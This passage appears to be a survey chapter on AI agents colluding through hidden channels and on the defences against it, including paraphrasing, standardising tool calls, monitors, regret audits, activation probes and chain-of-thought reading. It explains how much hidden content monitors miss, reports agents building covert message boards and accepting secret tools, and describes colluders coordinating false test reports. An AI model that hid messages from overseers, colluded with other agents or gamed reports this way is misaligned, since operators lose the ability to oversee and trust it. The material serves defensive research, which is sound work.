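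More reasoning didn't improve coordination. When one model reasoned for longer, it often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first answer on the list, which didn't help when the order was random. This is some evidence against Schroeder de Witt's expectation that more capable agents will coordinate better. But model size seemed to matter in a bargaining game where two players had to agree on who got each disk on a board, and both lost points when they disagreed. When two related models were paired with recorded human choices, the larger earned about as much as the smaller, but its human partners scored 32.0 on average, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners.

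These games are easier than the leak that Schroeder de Witt describes, because both players see the same short list of answers. A service and its owner would have to settle on a fact and on what each signal means without such a list. If they interpreted the signal differently, the owner would learn something false. But agents that work together for a long time have more shared experience to draw on than agents that play a single game. *Despite Instructions* (2026) finds that some pairs of agents build up shared expectations through repeated interaction, without anyone giving them a codebook. The second premise is therefore plausible for copies of one model with a common history, and weaker for agents from different companies that interact only once.

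### Whether the harm lies in single facts

The third premise holds for some secrets and not others. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from systems that are at risk only if data leaks continuously at a high rate. A small leak is enough to reveal Schroeder de Witt's examples, such as a diagnosis or membership of a protected group. Leaking a company's source code would take a continuous, high rate, since 20 bits of it are worth almost nothing.

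Collusion can also take just a single bit. Suppose the migration agent and api-worker must each report whether the tests passed, and the operator compares the two reports. A false report escapes detection only if both agents give the same one, so one bit meaning "say they passed" is enough. If each agent already expects the other to say "passed", they can give matching false reports without communicating, and no limit on their channels would prevent it.

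Larger joint projects require agents to exchange far more information. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few bits could have been enough to signal agents to start, but not to convey the method to agents that didn't already know it. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) cites studies of games in which language-model agents coordinate and cooperate better when they can communicate explicitly than when communication is restricted or absent. Those games are much simpler than a cyberattack, and a long project with many steps should depend on communication even more.

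A narrow channel therefore still helps prevent joint projects and the theft of long secrets, but it does little to prevent a leaked diagnosis or a false test report. For such cases, Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that whatever communication remains can't do unacceptable harm. An operator could keep the diagnosis away from any agent that shares a resource with outsiders, or rerun the tests instead of relying on two agents' reports.

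## Defences against hidden content when the carrier is an action

A cap on capacity still leaves an agent some room to hide content in ordinary tool calls. An operator can test the agent's output for signs of hidden content, or have the harness rewrite the output to remove any hidden content. Researchers developed most of these defences for text and images, and some of them fail when the carrier is a file name, a command or the order of two calls.

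### Cachin's measure

A test for hidden content compares an agent's output with what an innocent agent would have produced. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (2022) distinguishes false alarms, in which such a test flags an innocent output, from missed detections, in which it passes an output that carries a hidden message.

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how hard the comparison is, which Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies to agents. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent agent produces output x, and P_S(x) the probability that an agent hiding content produces it. The hidden content is ε-secure if

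D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)) ≤ ε.

D is the relative entropy, measured here in bits. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, an innocent agent might give its report one of two names, each half the time, while an agent hiding content uses the first name 68% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.1 bits.

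This number limits what any monitor can do. Take a monitor that never accuses an innocent agent and misses an agent hiding content with probability β. It bases its verdict on the output alone, so its verdicts on the two agents can't differ more, in relative entropy, than their outputs do. The innocent agent always gets the verdict "clean", and the other gets it with probability β. It follows that

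log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so β ≥ 2^(−ε).

With ε = 0.1, the monitor misses hidden content at least 93% of the time. If the agent's actions are independent, their relative entropies add up, so this minimum miss rate falls quickly.

| Independent actions examined together | Total ε, in bits | Lowest possible chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.001 |

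A real monitor can do much worse than this. In the example, innocent agents use both names, so a monitor with no false alarms can't flag either name and misses the hidden content every time, however many actions it examines. Examining more actions helps only if some false alarms are allowed.

### Linking one agent's actions over time

Suppose the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent agents and knows both sets of probabilities. The best possible test on a single file name catches about 1.4% of the agents hiding content, barely more than the 1% that random flagging would catch. If the monitor sees 100 independent names from each agent, it can flag any agent that used the first name at least 62 times. This rule flags about 1% of innocent agents and about 92% of agents hiding content.

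The monitor has to add up the evidence from all 100 names and decide once. If it judged each name separately, with a 1% false alarm rate per name, it would flag about 63% of innocent agents at least once.

Adding up evidence requires knowing which actions came from the same agent. This would have been difficult on OpenAI's package server, where many agents shared credentials. Restarts cause a similar problem if each session gets a new identity. Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's behaviour under a stable identifier, so that weak evidence from one session can count in the next. If gaps in the log leave the monitor with only 25 of the 100 actions, the lowest possible chance of a miss rises from 0.001 to about 0.18.

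Longer observation also limits how much an agent can hide. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) describes the "square root law", under which a sender whose hiding is imperfect will almost certainly be detected if its total hidden content grows faster than the square root of the number of outputs. An agent that takes 100 times as many actions can therefore hide only ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much per action. The law doesn't apply if P_C and P_S are identical, because then no number of actions gives the monitor any evidence.

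### When actions depend on one another

An agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so its actions are rarely independent. Adding up ε across actions can therefore overstate or understate the evidence.

If the migration agent chooses a file name once and uses it in 100 calls, the monitor has only one choice to judge. The lowest possible chance of a miss therefore stays at 0.93, and a monitor that treated the calls as 100 independent choices would put that chance far too low.

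The opposite error is to miss a difference that appears only across a sequence of choices. Suppose innocent agents pick one of two names at random each time, while another agent repeats its previous choice nine times out of ten. Both use each name half the time, so ε is zero for any single choice. But a monitor that examines the sequence gains about 0.74 bits from every choice after the first.

Ghanem argues that adding up ε overstates the evidence when messages are positively correlated. This is true of the reused file name, but not of the repeated choices, where the correlation is the evidence. A correct calculation uses the probability of each action given everything before it, which requires a model of how innocent agents behave over a whole task.

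A model of innocent behaviour is hard to build. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that building one for models' reasoning is circular, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which examples are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods. Tool calls are somewhat easier, because an operator can count how often agents use each option in a narrow task. But the counts, like any baseline, may include misbehaving agents, and the operator may have to redo them after changing the agents' model.

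Even a good model of innocent behaviour may not be enough to detect hidden content. Schroeder de Witt warns that capable tool-using agents may be able to construct channels that monitors cannot detect. That possibility is a reason to destroy hidden content without first trying to find it.

### Paraphrasing messages before delivery

The best-known defence is paraphrasing. The harness holds a message, a second model rewords it, and the harness delivers the new version. This should preserve the meaning but remove anything that depended on the sender's exact wording.

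Early results for paraphrasing were encouraging. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt found that good paraphrasing limited simple hiding schemes to an average of three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a message of a million characters, about the most that Claude Code's SendMessage accepts, could still carry around 3,000 hidden bits, or 375 characters. A year later, as Ghanem recounts, Mathew and colleagues showed that badly chosen training rewards can lead to hidden coordination that survives paraphrasing.

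*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) also found that general paraphrasing can leave much of the hidden content in a model's chain of thought intact. Telling the paraphraser which feature of the text to flatten worked much better. Across three models, this cut the share of messages that the receiver recovered in full by 58 to 72 percentage points.

The improved paraphraser still let through 20% to 41% of messages. The messages averaged fewer than five bits, so a random guess would have been right roughly one time in 20. Zhou and May tested the paraphraser on one hidden feature and one set of science questions. An operator would not normally know which feature to name.

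Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. They compare how much a message helps its intended reader with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If I_rec and I_sen are the two improvements, their "steganographic gap" is

1 − I_sen / I_rec.

In one test, models tracked a series of coin flips, and some had learned to reason in a private code. A coded text raised the intended reader's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the trusted model's by about four, a gap of 0.92 as a fraction of the intended reader's gain. Anwar and colleagues rewarded the paraphraser for shrinking this gap and penalised it whenever the intended reader's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the trusted model. A monitor could then read the paraphrased text, although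 nobody has shown that this works outside such a simple task.

Paraphrasing can also be used to test for hidden content. Anthropic has trained copies of a model on original and paraphrased reasoning and compared their performance, since a difference would suggest hidden content. Anwar and colleagues find the results hard to interpret. The copies may perform equally well because the hidden content survived the paraphrasing, or because they never learned to use it. They may perform differently because the paraphraser dropped an ordinary step of the reasoning.

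### Text that has to stay exact

Paraphrasing relies on a reader who can understand the same sentence in different wordings, but the reader of a tool call is usually a program that requires particular characters.

Suppose the migration agent writes, "The new column is tenant_id, and you can now build on main." A paraphraser can reword most of the sentence, but if it changes "tenant_id" to "customer number", api-worker will query a column that doesn't exist. The paraphraser therefore has to copy the parts that must stay exact, along with anything hidden in them.

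The same problem affects most of what agents pass to tools:

- A file name appears in other files, so changing it in one place breaks every reference to it.
- One wrong character makes a password, web address or record number useless.
- A rewritten program may behave differently, and tests can miss the difference.
- A database command with a different number in it does something different.

Paraphrasing can't affect actions that contain no wording, such as an agent's choice to install one package instead of another or to wait ten minutes before doing so.

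Anwar and colleagues' gap is more promising here because it depends on how a reader responds rather than on the message's form. An operator could replay api-worker's context with and without a particular file name, then do the same with a trusted model. The test needs a safe environment for trying out the responses and a task on which any benefit would show. It would miss a file name that matters only later, such as a week after the test.

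### Putting arguments into one standard form

The harness can instead remove differences that don't affect what the tool does. Agents commonly write a call's arguments in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The order of the fields makes no difference to most tools, but five fields can appear in 120 orders, enough to carry about 6.9 bits of hidden content. If the harness sorts the fields alphabetically, their order can no longer carry any.

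It can treat other details in the same way, by deleting invisible characters and writing dates, numbers and file paths in a single style. A code formatter can do this for a program's layout. Calls that differ only in these details then become identical, so the details can't carry hidden content and ε is zero for this part of the call.

Rewriting a tool call cannot remove hidden content from choices that the tool acts on without changing the job. If the migration could equally well copy 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rows at a time, the agent's choice can carry about 1.6 bits of hidden information. The operator could fix the number in advance, but would then have to make many small technical decisions that the agent was supposed to handle.

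Standardising can also damage legitimate content. The order of items in a list often matters, as do spaces and tabs in some programming languages. Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin ones they resemble would corrupt a Russian name, and some scripts need invisible characters to display correctly. A cryptographic signature covers the exact characters, so a message has to be signed after it is standardised.

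The harness has to standardise calls before they take effect. It should also keep each original call in a log that other agents can't read, because an odd field order may be evidence of hidden content. If a tool runs arbitrary commands, the harness can standardise the command but not the text that the resulting program writes to a shared folder.

### Letting the harness choose names

On OpenAI's second message board, agents wrote their messages as directory names. A harness could have prevented this by assigning the names itself. When an agent asked for a new directory, the harness would create one with a random code as its name and return that code to the agent.

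If the harness names each file with a code the agent can't influence, the agent can't hide information in the name, either as plain text or through a choice between plausible names. The harness should keep each name fixed and limit how many new names an agent can request, since otherwise the agent regains some choice. The agent can still pass information through the contents of each file and the number of files it creates.

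Replacing file names with random codes causes the most disruption in software projects. Many tools look for files with particular names, and programmers and agents both use the names to find their way around a project. If the names were random codes, api-worker would have to open file after file to find the one it needs.

The operator can reduce the damage by using random codes only for temporary files. For permanent files, the harness could derive names from a plan that a person has approved, or let the agent choose from a short list. A choice from four names carries at most two bits. Function and variable names are harder to assign because the agent invents hundreds of them as it works.

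### Fixing order and timing

The order in which an agent makes five independent file writes can carry about 6.9 bits, as the order of five fields can. The harness can hold the writes until the agent has finished, then carry them out in its own order.

Metere proposes a monitor that sorts each batch of images by a cryptographic hash, a code computed from each image's contents. He considers the channel closed unless someone breaks the hash function. That claim is too strong, because the agent may control the contents and so influence the order. A random order chosen by the harness avoids this problem.

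Reordering is safe only when the calls don't depend on one another. The migration agent has to create a column before filling it, and a set of screenshots may make sense only in their original order. The harness would have to track these dependencies, and a mistake could damage data.

To prevent agents from hiding content in the timing of messages, the harness can release messages at fixed intervals. In Metere's tests, rounding the times of messages left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing them at fixed intervals reduced it to zero. With one release every 30 seconds, a message waits 15 seconds on average, so an exchange of 12 messages takes about three minutes longer.

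A steady pace hides short gaps but not long ones. If the migration agent sends nothing for an hour, api-worker can still notice. Filler messages would hide the silence, but api-worker's model would have to process them unless the harness removed them before delivery. The harness also can't easily control the timing of every shared effect, such as when a long database command finishes.

### Limiting free text

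An operator can replace free-text messages with a form. The migration agent might choose one of four statuses, one of 32 columns and one of eight branches of the code. A completed form carries at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 bits, far less than free text can. Ghanem also expects tools that accept only structured arguments to leave less room for hidden content than tools that accept free text.

A form also makes messages easier to check. The harness can check the status "finished" against the database and refuse the message if the column isn't there. But an agent can still use ten bits to reveal a diagnosis or arrange a false test report, which is the problem of strategic confinement.

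The main drawback of forms is that they cover only what their designer expected. Suppose the migration succeeds but leaves three customers without a tenant number. If the form offers only "finished" and "failed", either answer will mislead api-worker. An agent with no approved way to report such a problem also has a reason to leave a note somewhere else.

A free-text field for exceptions would solve this. The harness could first send the text in that field to a person or a monitor, then deliver a paraphrase to the other agent. To keep exceptions manageable, the operator would have to add an option to the form whenever the same problem kept coming up.

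### A reference monitor for outgoing messages

In May 2026, Metere combined several of these defences in a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every outgoing message has to pass. It has ten components for text:

| Purpose | Components |
|---|---|
| Detecting | A tracker for passwords and other sensitive data, a scanner for text that looks like encoded data, and a check for repeated messages |
| Rewriting | A standardiser for characters and field order, a filter for odd spacing and punctuation, a fixed-rule rewriter for word choice and grammar, and a paraphrasing model |
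| Limiting | Random delays, limits on rate and volume with paced release, and filler messages |

Each component that processes a message can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel it. The standardiser comes first so the others work on clean text, and the scanner comes before the filter and the rewriters so it can measure what they will remove. The monitor generally cancels a message if a component that is enforcing its rules fails, but if the paraphrasing model fails, the original text goes through. Operators choose between this model and the fixed-rule rewriter, so no installation runs all ten components.

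To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs to hide random bits in messages and others to recover them. He measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, which is zero when the receiver does no better than chance. Each test of the text channels used 20 trials.

| Where the bits were hidden | Reduction with default settings | Reduction with everything enforced |
|---|---|---|
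| Invisible or look-alike characters, text-direction marks, field order | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms, blocks of encoded data | 0% | 100% |
| Timing | Not reported | 100% |

By default, the monitor only logs hidden content of the second kind, so in the tests it flagged all such content but delivered the messages unchanged. Metere chose these settings so that a new installation wouldn't damage legitimate messages, and he expects operators to switch on the stricter components once they know what their normal traffic looks like.

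The monitor degrades fine detail in images and audio unless the file carries a signature from a source the operator trusts. This removed bits hidden in individual pixels, but an image's overall brightness can still carry up to three bits, because removing those would make the image unusable.

These results are weaker evidence than the 100% figures suggest. Metere's company sells the software, and he wrote both the attacks and the defences. The attacks didn't adapt to what the monitor removed. He left the paraphrasing model out of the measurements because its output varies. The figures also measure only the hidden bits destroyed, not the harm to legitimate messages. For example, the scanner is designed to overestimate, and would count a harmless 1,000-character block of encoded data as up to 6,000 hidden bits.

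For agents that communicate through tools, the text checkpoint's larger limitation is its coverage. It processes the text of outgoing messages but not their metadata or interactive elements. It could process the text of a SendMessage call if the operator routed such messages through it, but it would miss a directory name on a package server unless the operator built another checkpoint there.

### A proposed detector for agents from several companies

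The harness can rewrite calls only from agents the operator controls. When agents from several companies meet on a shared marketplace, no single company can inspect the internals of all the models or change what they send. In August 2026, Ghanem proposed a detector for this situation that uses only the agents' visible messages, tool calls and timing.

It combines five signals:

- **Dependence on outcomes.** Over many runs, the detector estimates the mutual information between an agent's output and a result that colluders would want to control, such as which company wins an auction.
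- **Shuffled identities.** It exchanges the agents' names in the records and checks whether the pattern weakens. If a score is 12 with the real names, and shuffled names give an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the real score is three standard deviations above what chance would produce.
- **Unusual language.** It compares the agents' words and phrases with those normal for the task.
- **Timing.** It looks for regular patterns in the gaps between actions and in how often agents act.
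- **Tool use.** It measures how varied the agents' sequences of calls and their arguments are.

An agent that keeps its wording normal might still reveal collusion through its timing or tool calls, so a second program combines the signals into one score. To set the threshold, Ghanem would run the detector on groups of agents known not to be colluding. If he accepts a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, he would choose the score that only one in 1,000 of these groups exceeds. This works if the test groups resemble the agents on the real marketplace. An operator who sets the threshold from live traffic would still need to know which agents are not colluding.

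The proposal's main strength is its plan for testing. Ghanem wants to measure the detector against opponents that keep changing how they communicate, and to report how its performance declines over successive rounds. A high score against one fixed code would be weak evidence that the detector can catch an agent that switches to another.

No results exist yet. Ghanem labels every number in the paper's tables of detection rates an illustrative placeholder that real measurements must replace. The placeholder numbers reflect what he expects to find and are not evidence that the detector works.

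Ghanem's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those numbers. He shows that a monitor with false alarm rate α catches at most α + √(ε/2) of colluding groups, where ε is Cachin's measure in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If ε is 0.005 nats for everything the monitor sees, the monitor can do at most five percentage points better than chance. Ghanem concludes that detection can't work below some rate of hidden communication. Unless the hiding is perfect, that rate should fall as the monitor links more of an agent's actions, so it depends on the length of the record as well as on the agents.

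Ghanem also recognises that a search for hidden content will miss agents that collude through true, openly worded statements.

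## Detecting collusion without knowing where the messages are

The agents on OpenAI's package server wrote messages in directory names, mostly in readable English, but nobody was reading those names. An operator who doesn't know where agents write to one another can still examine the results of their work, the tools they accept, the internal state of their models and the reasoning they write down. These methods need different kinds of access, and each can flag something innocent as collusion.

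### Judges that read messages

The simplest method is to give the agents' messages to another language model, called a judge, and ask whether the agents are colluding. The judge can explain its score, but it can assess only the text it receives.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured how well judges detect collusion when they can't see the colluders' private channel. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 simulations, some members had private instructions to steer the vote to the other option without anyone noticing. When there were two or more such members, they could also message each other privately. The judges read only the public discussion.

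The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Two judges each reached 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent committees, one judge caught 25% of the collusion attempts before the vote and the other caught 10%.

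The judges did well after the vote because the votes revealed the colluders. A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990. Applying that rule requires knowing which option the colluders want, and it flags committees too late for an operator to prevent the decision.

The public discussion before the vote often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the preferred option. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that knew which option each member had argued for in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. They treat this as an upper limit for detection based on the members' public positions. Text monitors can exceed that limit, since the better judge and two trained text classifiers caught between 18% and 25% of attempts, presumably by picking up on wording or tone.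 The attempts in which no colluder publicly argued for the preferred option mostly failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

Text monitors do much better when they can read the text in which agents collude. In one set of recordings, agents began colluding without being told to and said so openly, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. But *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can recognise willing partners through ordinary-looking public conversation that monitors often fail to flag.

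### Measuring the result of a joint task

When agents collude at others' expense, some part of the result should be worse than if they had cooperated honestly. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure this loss. They give agents a task in the form of a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP, which has five parts:

- A, a set of agents
- X, the decisions that the agents have to make
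- D, the options for each decision
- F, a set of functions that award points, each depending on some of the decisions
- α, a rule that assigns each decision to one agent.

The agents are supposed to maximise the total points. They first exchange messages, then make their decisions through tool calls. Unlike in a Dec-POMDP, the agents decide only once, so a poor result can't come from the delayed effects of earlier actions. An auditor can also calculate the total points for other decisions without running the agents again.

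Regret is the difference between the best possible total and the total the agents achieved:

regret = F(x*) − F(x),

where x is the set of decisions they made and x* is the best set. When nobody can calculate the best set, the result of a normal run can take its place.

Suppose that the migration agent, api-worker and a reporting agent each have to run a job on a shared server, either in the morning or in the evening. They earn these points:

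| Agent | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Migration agent | 3 | 2 |
| Api-worker | 3 | 2 |
| Reporting agent | 6 | 1 |

If all three agents choose the morning, the server slows down and each loses two points. In the best plan, the reporting agent and one other agent run in the morning and the third runs in the evening, for a total of 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 points.

Now suppose the migration agent and api-worker agree to take the morning and tell the reporting agent there is no room for its job. The reporting job then runs in the evening, and the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The regret is 11 − 7 = 4. Compared with the best plan, the pair gains one point and the reporting agent loses five.

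To find out who benefited, which the overall regret doesn't show, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own decision. The reporting agent would have earned 6 − 2 = 4 points in the crowded morning instead of 1, so its regret is 3. Neither of the other two could have done better by switching, so their regret is 0. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it, here 3 − 0 = 3. Under the best plan it is 0.

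They describe partial collusion with a weight, λ. An agent behaves as if it were maximising

(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF_c,

where Fₙ is the joint total and F_c is the colluders' own goal. In the example, the agreement costs the joint task four points and earns the pair one, so the pair prefers it only if λ is above 0.8. The agents don't calculate λ. It is the auditor's way of describing how strongly they favour their own group.

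None of these calculations uses the agents' messages, so it doesn't matter where the pair made its agreement. But the numbers would be the same if the reporting agent had misread the schedule and chosen the evening by mistake, so the coalition advantage shows that a result favoured two agents without showing that they agreed on it.

The auditor also has to know which agents to compare, and Nakamura and colleagues assume that it does. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 4 for three agents and 1,013 for ten. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board had more than 700,000 possible pairs. An auditor that checks every possible group will find some with a large advantage by luck.

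### When words and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents in a group a secret channel. In one condition the two had no instruction to collude, and in the other they had to maximise their combined points. A judge scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares the results with those from runs without a secret channel.

| Instruction to the two agents | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose judge score rose by at least one point |
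|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise their combined points | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Without an instruction, the judge's scores changed little for most of the models where the pair gained an advantage over the other agents. Nakamura and colleagues call this hidden collusion. Even with the instruction, models with higher judge scores didn't tend to have a higher coalition advantage.

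But the evidence for hidden collusion is weak. If the secret channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to go up as down, and the chance of 11 or more of the 19 going up would be about one in three, compared with about one in 100 for 15 or more. A second channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which may itself help them coordinate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. In their example of a secret message without an instruction, one agent suggests that the two avoid choosing the same task, which could help the whole group.

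They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. Colluders may lack the means to do harm. In a simulated hospital system, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies could lower the overall result when told to. Groups of ordinary departments had fewer available actions, and with one model their sabotage left regret at 0.07, within the range for normal operation. A judge that flagged such a plan would correctly identify the intention but misjudge the effect. An operator should still want to know about the plan, since the same agents might later get control of the supplies.

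Collusion can also do harm that the joint score doesn't show. In a scheduling test, colluders repeated a false claim about one colleague, for example that it was away all week. With more colluders, more of the other agents believed the claim, but the joint score changed less than their beliefs did. An operator who looked only at the score could miss that most of the group believed something false.

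Results are hardest to measure when nobody has defined a score. The operator can calculate regret for three jobs on a server, but not for a rewritten program that could have taken thousands of acceptable forms. The operator can instead compare the results with earlier runs if the task and the agents' models stay much the same.

### Which tools agents accept

To collude, agents may need a way to communicate, and the operator may be able to see them accept one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept secret tools by offering an agent in four-player games either a private message channel or private strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse without a penalty. If it accepted, it named a partner, and the tool became active only if the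 partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same message channel neutrally, without saying it was unfair, Qwen accepted it 58% of the time and Claude 100%. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models.

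The goal of winning only partly explains the models' behaviour. When the instructions no longer told agents to maximise their points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the message channel every time.

The results suggest that using such an offer as a decoy, and logging which agents accept it, would be a poor way to detect collusion. If nearly every agent accepts, acceptance doesn't help an operator find the ones that will do harm. If acceptance depends on how the tool is described, an agent that refuses might still accept the same tool under another description.

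The agents' behaviour after they accepted is more informative. Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play Liar's Bar, a card game in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. After two players gained the private channel, their challenge rate against all players, not only each other, fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Nearly three-quarters of their private messages contained an agreement not to challenge each other.

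A monitor could have noticed the drop in challenges from the game record without knowing about the channel. In a software project, the equivalent is how often one agent rejects another's work. If api-worker sent back 30% of the migration agent's changes one month and 3% the next, the operator would have a reason to investigate. The migration agent may be making fewer mistakes, though, so the operator should have someone else check a sample of the approved changes.

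Logging which tools agents accept works only if the harness offers the tool and records whether agents accept it. This logging would have missed the message boards on OpenAI's package server, because the agents built them with access they already had.

### Probes on a model's internal state

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect something about the model's state, such as whether the model is lying. A probe doesn't depend on the agent's messages, so the operator can use one without knowing which channel the agents use.

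Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied probes to groups of agents and introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for them. They trained the probes on discussions in committees of four, where some agents had instructions to steer the vote. The method has four steps:

1. Record each agent's activations, z.
2. Find the direction, d, that best separates the activations of colluders from those of honest agents.
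3. Give each agent the score s = z · d, which is higher the further its activations lie in that direction.
4. Combine the scores into one number for the group.

Rose and colleagues compared five ways of detecting a colluding group, most of which use these scores. One takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the other two. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the second rule gives 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. If only one agent stands out, with scores of 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gives 1.15 − 0.05 = 1.1. The first rule gives 2.1 in both cases. The second is better at picking out pairs, but it assumes there are two colluders. No single rule was best on every test.

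They then tested the trained probes on new tasks. In one, a player in a card game secretly signalled to a partner through ordinary conversation. The best rule reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. A Claude Sonnet judge caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs from the transcripts, even after seeing examples of collusion from the probes' training data. The probes did less well on other tasks, which included sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. The best rule caught 38% of the colluding runs there at a false alarm rate of 1%.

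Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on pairs of agents that, unlike these colluders, had no instructions to collude. The agents had to check each other's work, but an error in the system prevented them from seeing enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it could not verify. Three of the five rules did no better than chance at recognising these rounds, and the best reached 0.73. It isn't clear that the agents were colluding, because they may just have judged the work badly.

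### What the probes respond to

In NARCBench's committees, the colluders were the only agents told to collude. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe they trained on their own committees with NARCBench's method couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their version of another published detector, which looks for agents whose internal state differs from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

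Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, with refusers included among the innocent examples. It separated the two groups perfectly and caught 86% of attempts before the vote, at a false alarm rate of 1%. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' contexts and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less with two other models and in a code review task, to between 0.75 and 0.80. This suggests that most of the evidence comes from the instruction, though some comes from elsewhere.

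Their other controls help to separate the possible explanations.

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use only message length, number of messages, speaking order and committee size | Whether a monitor needs the activations at all | AUROC of 0.88 against agents with no instruction, but 0.54 against refusers |
| Compare instructed colluders that acted with those that didn't | Whether the alarm follows the behaviour | The stronger probe flagged 90% of runs where they acted and 59% where they didn't |
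| Let agents with the same instruction choose whether to join | Whether a probe can recognise the decision | A new probe trained on these choices reached 0.98 on unseen cases |
| Train the goal into the model, with no instruction | Whether a probe can recognise a goal from another source | The stronger probe reached 0.995, but flagged 21% to 28% of innocent committees |

The third control shows that activations contain some information about the agent's decision. The probe trained on free choices also kept more of its accuracy than the stronger probe when the instruction was removed, scoring an AUROC of 0.73. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, even its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts, and more training examples did not help. It raised false alarms most often on honest agents that coordinated in private, so it may partly detect agreement rather than collusion.

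The result of 0.995 for trained goals is also uncertain, because Mohsin and Rahman created the goal by training a model on colluders' replies, and the probe may have recognised some trace of that training other than the goal. In a separate test, warning agents about the monitor and telling colluders to evade it reduced the share of attempts caught from 87% to 55%.

The doubt about instructions also applies to NARCBench's card game, where the two partners had received instructions too and agreed on their signals in private. The near-perfect scores on that game therefore don't show that a probe can recognise a hidden signal between agents that nobody told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on the recordings of agents that colluded openly without instructions, although counting words worked well on them.

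This limits how much probes could have helped at OpenAI, where nobody had told the agents to build a message board. Mohsin and Rahman suggest using a probe to recognise instructions that the monitor can't see, such as one that someone has slipped into an agent's input. The probe might also detect an agent's request on a hidden message board for others to join an attack. But it would probably also flag agents that read the request and ignored it.

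Probes need access to the internal state of every agent. A company that trains its own models has this access, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet does not.

### Reading chains of thought

An agent's chain of thought can reveal both what it intends and which channel it plans to use, as it did with the agent that left the first note on OpenAI's package server. If a monitor had flagged that agent's reasoning on May 12, it could have warned OpenAI 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could also have learned from the reasoning where to look for further messages, which it could not learn from a regret score or a probe.

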